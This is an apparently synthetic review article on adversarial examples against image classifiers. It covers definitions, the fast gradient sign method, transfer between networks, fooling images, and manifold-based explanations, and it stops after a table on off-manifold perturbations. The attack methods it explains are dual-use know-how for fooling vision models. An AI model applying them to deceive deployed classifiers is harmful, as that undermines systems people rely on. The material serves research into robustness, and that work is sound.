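# Adversarial examples and the hidden errors of trained neural networks

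## Classifiers, training distributions and what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually by a small amount, so that the model gets it wrong while the input still looks ordinary. In the standard example, a program changes the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now labels it as another animal. Such inputs are a concern for computer security because an attacker can use them. They also bear on what a network has learned when it scores well on tests. In 2018 the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took them as a sign that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves "weird squiggles" in the functions it produces. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes and assesses this claim.

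### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, written as a list of numbers, and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, spread equally over ten classes such as cat, frog, ship and truck (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A picture is then a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier assigns ten probabilities to every point in that space, including the great majority that look like television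 static.

The function depends on the network's weights, often many millions of them, and training sets their values. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.01 if the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it assigns 0.01. Gradient descent takes a small batch of training images, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another batch. In symbols, each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights, x for the images, y for their labels and η for a small step size.

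*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes the goal of this procedure as minimising the expected (average) loss over the training distribution, the probability distribution that the training inputs come from. That distribution is unknown, so in practice one minimises the mean loss over the training images instead. To check how well this worked, one tests the network on other images from the same distribution that were not used in training. The score is the share of this test set that the network labels correctly.

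The score is a sound measure of average error on that distribution. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best networks reach about 100 per cent on CIFAR-10. But if a kind of input turns up once in a billion draws, a network can mislabel every example of it and a test on 10,000 images will almost certainly not reveal the errors. A more common problem, which Mądry and Kolter describe in their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, is that the inputs a network meets in use do not follow the distribution it trained on. Neither the expected loss nor its estimate from data includes an adversary, so Mądry and colleagues conclude that it is no surprise when ordinary training gives no protection against one.

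### Intended and learned labelling

The makers of a cat detector want the right answer for every picture of a cat, including pictures nobody has taken yet, not just a low average error. The intended labelling gives each possible input the answer they would want, and the learned labelling gives it the trained network's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) model the intended labelling as an oracle, a function that maps every input either to its true label or, if nobody could label it, to a garbage class. They treat the inputs that can occur in the data as only part of those that people can label, since datasets are tidied selections in which many recognisable pictures would never appear.

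The data ensure that the learned labels match the intended ones only where there are data. The following example comes from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), with numbers added. Each input is a pair (a, b), and the intended label is the sign of a. In all the data b is zero, so the inputs lie along a line. If the learned rule is the sign of a + 10b, it agrees with the intended rule on every training and test input, and its test score is perfect. But at the point (0.5, 0), moving b to −0.06 makes the learned score 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and flips the learned label to negative. The intended label is still positive, and would stay positive until a had dropped by 0.5. The learned rule therefore fails very close to the data, and no test set from the same distribution could reveal the failure.

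According to the same textbook, a classifier that makes no errors on the data can have adversarial examples only if some inputs that make sense to a person could not occur in the data. A classifier that does make errors on the data can also have adversarial examples within the data, but doesn't have to.

### The derivative with respect to the picture

An attacker can use the same calculus that trains a network. The loss depends on both the weights and the picture. Training keeps the picture fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the picture. This gives 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Following the slopes uphill for a few small steps leads to a picture on which the network does badly. If δ is the list of changes to the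 colour values, the attacker is looking for the δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

Without a limit on δ this would be trivial, because the program could turn the picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. Attackers therefore keep the size of δ, measured in a stated norm, within a perturbation budget ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an L-infinity budget of ε = 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this budget all 3,072 values in an image can change at once, each by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the range.

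The two norms allow different kinds of change. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An L2 limit of that size would also allow changing only one pixel, from black to white, since three values then change by 1 each and √3 is about 1.73. For comparison, two pictures of random static are typically about 22.6 apart in L2 distance.

A change of 8/255 may be visible, so the usual word "imperceptible" is too strong. When Redgrave and Czajka asked people to spot altered images, the participants almost always missed the faintest changes but noticed stronger ones fairly often.

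### Why the definition needs a person

The textbook definition of an adversarial example has hardly changed in a decade. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) still defines it as an image x plus a change δ within the budget, such that the network's label for x + δ differs from the true label y. The attacker still searches for it by maximising the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks one particular wrong label. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) adds the sensible condition that the network must have labelled the original image correctly.

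The formula applies y, the true label of x, to x + δ, a different picture that nobody has labelled. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions that deal with this problem in different ways. Below, f is the learned labelling, c the intended one and x′ the altered input.

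| Definition | Condition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The network's label after the change with its label before |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The network's new label with the true label of the original |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The network's new label with the true label of the altered input |

A program can check the prediction-change definition without any labels, and the corrupted-instance definition with the label from the dataset. The error-region definition is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a mistake, but it requires c(x′), the true label of an image that did not exist until the attack produced it. The three definitions agree when the network classified the original correctly and the change did not alter the true label. Researchers mostly assume the second condition. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer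 Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) does so explicitly, treating the human label of the clean image as correct and the perturbations as too small to change the true class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead makes the condition part of the definition, so a change that alters the true label is never adversarial, however small.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that guarantees the label by itself is as hard as the original classification problem. Suppose a distance measure put each input closer to every input of its own class than to any input of another class. With one labelled input per class, you could then label every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled one, so anyone who could build such a measure would already have a perfect classifier.

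The usual assumption does fail in practice. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to try to change which digit people saw, while staying within an L-infinity budget of 0.4, a size that some published defences claimed to cover. Their automatic method changed the label that people gave in 37 per cent of cases, and alterations by hand did so in 88 per cent. One network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 per cent of test images, no change within that budget could alter its correct prediction. It agreed with the human labellers on only 60 per cent of the automatic alterations and 12 per cent of the manual ones, because it kept predicting the original digit after the digit had changed. The problem is milder on CIFAR-10, where the budget is more than ten times smaller, but it still occurs. From a small study with human labellers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that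 about 10 per cent of the images produced by attacking their most robust network no longer fitted their original label.

A program can find inputs that raise the loss, but only a person can confirm that the picture still shows the same thing. This is why *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes adversarial examples as not "machine-checkable".

Researchers disagree about how much authority that person has. *MagNet* (2017) equates the ground truth with people's prevailing judgement. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the standard is correct behaviour, and that human labellers are at best a good approximation to it because people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Goodfellow would also drop the requirement of a small change and count any input that somebody designs to cause a mistake, as *Motivating the Rules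 of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) does. This broader definition suits security work, where an attacker has no reason to be subtle. The requirement is worth keeping for finding out what a network has learned, because a small change gives a reason, though a fallible one, to think that the right answer has stayed the same. Neither definition covers mistakes on unaltered test images, which *MagNet* attributes to ordinary poor generalisation.

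### Typical by whose test

"Looks ordinary" needs to be defined as carefully as "wrong". Natural pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, and choosing the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture at random almost always gives static. Natural inputs lie near a thin, low-dimensional region that researchers call the data manifold. It is low-dimensional because a natural picture of a frog takes 3,072 numbers to write down but can vary in far fewer independent ways, such as pose, light and background. Salvatore and colleagues estimate the number of independent ways for the classes of CIFAR-10 at roughly 10 by one statistical measure and 20 by another.

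A typical input is one that passes for an ordinary draw from the training distribution. There are three possible ways to judge this. A person can look at the picture, a density model (trained to estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution) can give it a score, or the classifier's own confidence in a label can serve as the test.

A person, the training distribution and the classifier can easily disagree about an image. A photograph of a dog with a carefully computed pattern of changes, none above 8/255, still looks like a normal photograph of a dog to a person. The training distribution might almost never produce it, because cameras do not make such patterns. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* places its own altered panda outside the data for this reason, while still counting "panda" as the right label. The classifier may give "cat" a higher probability for the altered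 dog than it gives for many real cats. Its confidence is a poor guide to whether an image resembles the training data. Salvatore and colleagues started from static and used gradient ascent until a standard network gave a chosen class a probability above 90 per cent. The resulting images still looked like static, and they varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class on the same measure. Yudkowsky's claim concerns inputs that seem typical of the training data, so it depends partly on how much probability density models assign to adversarial examples, which is an empirical question.

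The network in that experiment labelled 94.78 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labelled correctly after the strongest attacks tried within a budget of 8/255, was zero. For every test image that it labelled correctly, the attacks found another that looked much the same and that it labelled wrongly. Its accuracy on the original images gave no indication of these errors.

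## 2013 to 2015: the discovery and the first explanations

At the end of 2013, researchers first saw that a network can score well on a test set and still misclassify an image almost identical to each test image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images for every network they examined. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces earlier attacks on classifiers back to tricks for getting spam past linear filters, and reports that by 2013 some people hoped nonlinear classifiers would resist better. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to evade both nonlinear support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues added the finding that the changes could be too small to see,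 even when they fooled the best photograph classifiers of the day, and that images that fooled one network often fooled another.

### The search for the smallest change

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change r, in L2 distance, such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in general, so they minimised a substitute:

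c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss term falls as the network gives l more probability, and the other term grows with the size of the change. The constant c sets how much the size term counts. If c is too high, the minimisation leaves the image unchanged, and if it is too low, the label flips but the change is larger than it needs to be. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes repeating the minimisation with different values of c and keeping the one that gives the closest mislabelled image.

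They ran this search on three sets of data. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, with 60,000 for training. They used it to train linear classifiers, small networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). For photographs, they used AlexNet, which had won the 2012 competition on the ImageNet collection. They also attacked a car detector built on a network of about a billion weights that had learned without labels from some ten million YouTube images.

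The search succeeded on every image tried. It made AlexNet label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel) was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an image file.

The MNIST results show that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. One small network had a test error of 1.64 per cent. Tailored changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, while random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5 per cent of them. Under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the network still labelled about half of them correctly. A linear classifier with no hidden layers failed at a distortion of 0.062, so the problem does not require depth.

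### Whether each network has its own faults

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether these errors were accidents of each network's training. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so each network might have errors that no other network shares. The researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with hidden layers of different sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same layout as A. Then they altered the test digits to fool one network and showed them to the others.

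| Change to the test digits | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged to a distortion of 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Smallest change that fools C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| The same change, enlarged to a distortion of 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise with a distortion of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

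All three networks mislabel about 2 per cent of unaltered test digits, so the smallest changes made for A raise C's error rate only modestly. When enlarged, the changes cause C to mislabel 43 per cent of digits, sixteen times the rate for random noise of the same size, although A and C had no training images in common. In a separate comparison in the paper, a heavily constrained linear classifier mislabelled 21.1 per cent of the digits altered to fool another network, but it also mislabelled 21.2 per cent of the unaltered ones, so this result is not evidence of transfer.

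Enlarging the change helps because a minimal change stops just past the first network's decision boundary, the surface where the label flips, and the second network's boundary may lie a little further on. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured this gap for a pair of MNIST networks in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). Along the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in L2 distance, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart, so overshooting by a fifth was enough on average. When they allowed changes of up to 5 in L2 distance, they found about 44 mutually perpendicular directions that fooled one network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. For two convolutional networks (the usual type for images), the numbers were about 15 and 2.

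Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested in another way whether each network has its own faults. They trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. If the faults were independent, the other eleven networks should outweigh the one under attack. But examples made to fool just one network gave the averaged predictions an error rate of 87.9 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent for examples made to fool all twelve together.

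So chance in training can't be the main source of these errors. They must come from something the networks share, whether that is the data, the training method or the kind of function a network can easily represent. Two networks that compute the same function trivially share every adversarial example, as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes. Surprisingly, networks trained separately come close to this even on inputs where nothing in the data would make them agree.

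Adversarial examples often transfer between models, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which they did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers, though both were fragile. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between close relatives, such as a smaller and a larger version of one design, and weaker transfer between different designs after ordinary training. In tests on detectors of faked images, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended on the pair of networks, especially on whether they shared an architecture, pretraining or data. A network may therefore withstand examples made on another network only because the two are too different. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that examples made on neural networks also fool older classifiers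 that work from hand-designed features.

### Pockets and rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well can have an error next to nearly every image. They suggested that adversarial inputs form "pockets" that are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but also dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near every test image. They said they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

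Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one (a ratio of two whole numbers). A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets a perfect test score. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so a classifier can have a perfect test score and still make errors arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin's main complaint is that this doesn't explain why gradient descent would produce such a peculiar rule.

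The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true of a network. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong label wins by some margin at one point, it also wins at every point close enough. Each such error therefore sits inside a small ball of errors, whereas every interval around a rational number also contains irrational numbers. To gauge the size of these regions, Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image a hundred times and recorded the labels. Moving all the images out of the wrong region took noise considerably stronger than the original alteration. The regions are therefore sizeable, which is evidence against fine, isolated pockets, though the correctly labelled originals withstood noise much better. The result leaves open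 the other part of the conjecture, that the training distribution almost never produces such inputs.

Szegedy and colleagues also computed an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers can magnify the distance between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, about 790,000, is an upper bound for the whole network. Small bounds would have ruled out adversarial examples, but large ones prove little because real images may never come close to the worst case.

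### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks misclassify adversarial examples because they are too linear. They rejected the earlier explanation that networks are too nonlinear and that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets of the input space.

A simple linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two labels by the sign of the total, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the score becomes w·x + w·η. When no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker can raise the score most by adding ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each pixel with a negative weight, so η = ε sign(w). Each of these changes raises the score, and with n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the total increase is εmn. Reversing the changes lowers the score by the same amount. For a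 fixed ε, the effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a logistic classifier gives each one a weight of size 0.01, changing a single value by 8/255, or about 0.031, moves the score by only 0.0003. If every value changes by that amount, with each sign chosen to lower the score, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by √3072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Choosing the signs therefore makes the effect about √3072, or 55, times as large, though every value changes by the same amount in both cases. For an image with a score of 0.5, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 62 per cent. Random changes barely affect this, while the chosen changes lower the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39 per cent.

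This explains why Szegedy and colleagues had found networks more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes. Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers in general tolerate more random noise than adversarial change, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the analysis to classifiers, including deep networks, whose boundaries are nearly flat close to the data.

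A deep network isn't a linear function, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the loss is roughly linear around an image, its gradient with respect to the picture can take the place of the weights:

η = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

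They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, where the earlier search needed many, and it made training on adversarial examples practical.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told threes from sevens from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15 per cent of the altered images. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to rescaled pixel values, so it can't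 be compared directly with 8/255.

The linear view also offers a possible explanation of why examples that fool one network often fool others. Any change whose direction agrees well enough with the gradient can cause an error, so the errors fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, which is much the same whichever part of the data it is trained on. They tested this with digits altered to fool a maxout network. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time. For an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to stored templates, the figure was 54.3 per cent. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a large part of the shared errors but not all of them.

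### What linearity leaves out

Tanay and Griffin objected that the argument accounts only for the growth of the attacker's contribution, w·η. The score of the image itself, w·x, also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio between the two need not change. In the worked example, a shift of 0.96 matters because the score was 0.5. With a score of 50, the attack would have failed. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, more than fifty times as many pixels. A linear classifier had the same error rate of 2.7 per cent at both sizes, and the changes needed to fool it were equally visible.

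They also constructed a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Every image in their toy problem has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier has weights near zero on the left half and uniform weights on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey to white, and by then a person would change the label too. The input has 10,000 dimensions, so neither high dimensionality nor linearity is enough to make a classifier fragile.

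Two linear classifiers can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates this by taking a classifier of threes and sevens and adding weight along a direction in which natural digits hardly vary. Accuracy on natural digits stays the same, while the change needed to fool the classifier shrinks as the added weight grows. The rule "sign of a + 10b", which looked perfect on data where b was always zero, was an extreme case. Linearity thus explains how tiny changes can add up, but whether they do depends on which of the many equally accurate classifiers training produces.

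The linear explanation can be tested more directly in deep networks. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to find every linear piece along the line between two inputs. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its one-step adversarial copy would lie on the same piece. They found many pieces in between, and more in the adversarial direction than in random ones. Using the slope at the original image to estimate the slopes along the line also gave an average error above 250 per cent. The sign attack therefore works even where its linear assumption is badly wrong, so its success is weaker evidence for the explanation than Goodfellow and colleagues thought. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not turned out more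 robust, and attributes the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to non-robust features that different networks learn from the same data.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a newer explanation, based on the fact that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. The internal directions for different concepts then have to overlap, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. The team showed in artificial settings that this overlap alone is enough to create adversarial examples, and they offer it as an addition to the earlier explanations.

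### Fooling images

In December 2014, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) drew attention to a different kind of error. A program evolved pictures from scratch rather than from a photograph, changing them at random and keeping whichever picture a network assigned to a class with the most confidence. One version of the program altered individual pixels and produced something like television static. Another altered a small formula that draws the picture, which produced regular patterns.

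Fewer than 50 rounds of evolution produced static that a network trained on MNIST classified as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. Static was less effective on ImageNet, where the median confidence over the thousand classes was only about 22 per cent, though it passed 99 per cent for 45 of them. The patterns reached a median of 88 per cent. Many of them contained a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but nothing a person would call a baseball. Some of the patterns also transferred between networks. A second ImageNet network that differed only in its random starting weights gave the same label to 64 per cent of them, and the figure was about 20 per cent between two different designs.

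Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling images to the training set as a separate class. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of this did not help, because the evolutionary algorithm produced new fooling images each time. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88 to 12 per cent.

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such inputs can be found without evolutionary search. They fed random noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and it gave some class a probability above one half for 93.4 per cent of the samples. It labelled nearly half of these samples "frog" and none "ship" or "truck". This fits the linear view, since a linear score becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the data. An RBF network trained on MNIST, which has no confidence far from its templates, made no such mistakes on random noise.

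Fooling images are errors, but they can't serve as examples of squiggles because no person would take them for typical inputs. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a model that also estimates how probable an input is would be harder to fool, because it could give less weight to its answer when the input is improbable. In one early test on adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained to model the digits themselves mislabelled 97.5 per cent of altered digits, compared with 0.88 per cent of ordinary test digits. They acknowledged that another form of such training might do better.

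The statistician Cosma Shalizi responded early from outside the field in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, which grew out of a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that alters the network's label, and Nguyen and colleagues for the largest change that does not. Shalizi compared the two findings, which together imply that the sets of pictures a network treats as alike are nothing like the sets that people treat as alike. Shalizi suspected that any method using very many features would share this weakness and suggested trying a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had already done.

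Shalizi saw no overfitting in the usual sense, since the networks did well on new images from the same source. He was also unpersuaded by the calculation of how far each layer can stretch a change, because it describes the function as a whole and not its behaviour near a given image. He argued in the notes, under the heading "be careful what you wish for", that the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". Training rewards correct answers at the training images, but even millions of images are isolated points with wide gaps around them, and training does not require the function to be smooth in those gaps.

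## From 2016: whether adversarial examples lie off the training distribution

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial inputs are too improbable to turn up in a test set, but they did not measure the probability. From 2016 onwards, other researchers tried to, either by estimating how far the altered images lie from the data manifold or by training density models to score how probable the images are. Both methods miss some cases, which are easiest to see in a distribution simple enough to work out by hand.

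### What a test of typicality can miss

Suppose an input is a list of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared distance from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squares and averages 3,072. The distance itself is about √3072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.71, so practically every draw lies in a thin shell. The density is highest at the origin, but almost no draw lands near it. Typical draws therefore have a density far below the maximum, and an input with an unusually high density is as suspicious as one with an unusually low density.

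Shifting one of these draws by a distance of 1 in a random direction changes its squared radius from r² to r² + 2s + 1, where s is the component of the draw along the shift and is usually about 1 in size. The radius therefore changes by only about 0.02, or 3 per cent of its normal spread, so a test based on the radius will miss the shift.

The colour values in natural images, by contrast, depend on one another, so the images vary widely along some directions in the space of pictures and hardly at all along others. Suppose the standard deviation along one direction is 0.01. A shift of 0.1 along it is ten standard deviations, which would occur by chance less than once in 10²² draws. If the direction involves all 3,072 colour values equally, each value changes by 0.1/√3072, or 0.0018, which is less than half of one of the 255 steps in an image file and too small to see.

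A model that knows the covariance of the data (how strongly the values vary together) can detect this shift by measuring along the narrow direction. The logarithm of the density, a single score for the whole image, is less sensitive. It varies between ordinary draws with a standard deviation of about 39, and the shift lowers it by about 50, which is noticeable but not extreme. Shifts of 0.1 along four such directions have a total length of only 0.2, but they lower the score by about 200, or five standard deviations. The same altered image can therefore look typical or nearly impossible, depending on whether the model has learned the narrow directions and how its score combines them.

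### Boundaries that run close to the data

Most accounts of adversarial examples as off-distribution inputs start from these narrow directions. Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the decision boundary leans along them, which they called boundary tilting. The training and test images occupy a thin sheet in the space of pictures. The boundary has to cross the sheet where the classes meet, but the data do not determine how it continues beyond the sheet. If it tilts until it is nearly parallel to the sheet, a small step off the sheet can carry any image across the boundary and give it a wrong label.

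They calculated how few labels change when a linear classifier is tilted. If the data have a variance of 1 along the direction that separates the classes and one millionth along another, turning the classifier's weights from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the narrow direction changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels. But for an image one unit from the boundary along the useful direction, the shortest distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. If the data have no variance in the narrow direction, a tilt changes no labels, however close it brings the boundary. The rule "sign of a + 10b" on data where b is always zero is an example, with a tilt of about 84 degrees.

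In this picture, a flat boundary is enough to produce the errors, without any scattered pockets. It also explains why random noise does little harm: a random change has only a tiny component along any single direction. The calculation covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin had no comparable analysis of a deep network.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) counted the directions that lead off the manifold. This number, the codimension, is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold. If natural images of a class have about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate for CIFAR-10, the codimension is about 3,050. To withstand every change of length ε, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has as many dimensions as the input space.

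Training images can cover the manifold well and still leave nearly all of the tube around it empty. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that for a fixed number of training examples, the share of the tube that lies within ε of an example falls to zero as the codimension grows. One of their test cases has two flat squares, one for each class, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. Balls of radius 1 around 450 training points cover both squares. By their formula, the same balls in 500 dimensions fill at most 0.7 per cent of the tube of radius 1 around the squares.

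To test whether networks make errors in the uncovered part, they trained some on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. They then added dimensions in which the data never vary. A perfect classifier would still have tolerated changes of up to 1 in any direction, but the networks became steadily easier to fool as the number of dimensions increased. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, labelled almost all of the same altered inputs correctly. High codimension therefore makes these errors possible but not inevitable.

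They also measured the angle at which the perturbations leave the circles. With a codimension of 1, 88 per cent of perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with 11 per cent of random directions. The figures were 97 and 41 per cent with a codimension of 10, 96 and 92 per cent with 100, and 93 and more than 99.9 per cent with 500. When the codimension is in the hundreds, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a curve, so the angle alone is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

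### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, described how training could bring a boundary so close to the data. In the first phase, which they call clinging, gradient descent quickly pulls the boundary towards the manifold. In the second, slower phase, it bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that each training image is on the correct side. If the images of cats and of guacamole lie on one horizontal sheet, the finished boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole.

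The model accounts for two puzzling features of adversarial examples. The changes are tiny because the boundary is close and the network's scores rise steeply perpendicular to the sheet, so shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes. A change that switches the label from "cat" to "guacamole" doesn't look green or mushy because it moves the picture straight off the sheet and hardly any nearer to real pictures of guacamole. Shamir and colleagues left open why the same changes so often fool other networks.

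In small artificial problems, where the data lie along a line or on a plane, the researchers could plot the boundary. It first moved close to the data, then formed dimples around the training examples. The boundary cannot be plotted for photographs, so for a network trained on CIFAR-10 they tracked the average distance from the test images to the boundary. This distance dropped during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. The result fits the dimpled manifold model, but the evidence is indirect, since the distance was already small before training began.

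Their measurements on real images are more informative. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a short code and rebuilds it. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They split each adversarial change into a part along this approximate manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Then they repeated the attack, letting it change the image only along the manifold or only off it.

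| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change compared with its on-manifold part, in length | 3.7 times | 5.6 times | 5.5 times |
| The same ratio expected for a random change | 7.0 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times |
| Change needed when restricted to the manifold, compared with an unrestricted attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Change needed when restricted to off-manifold directions | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

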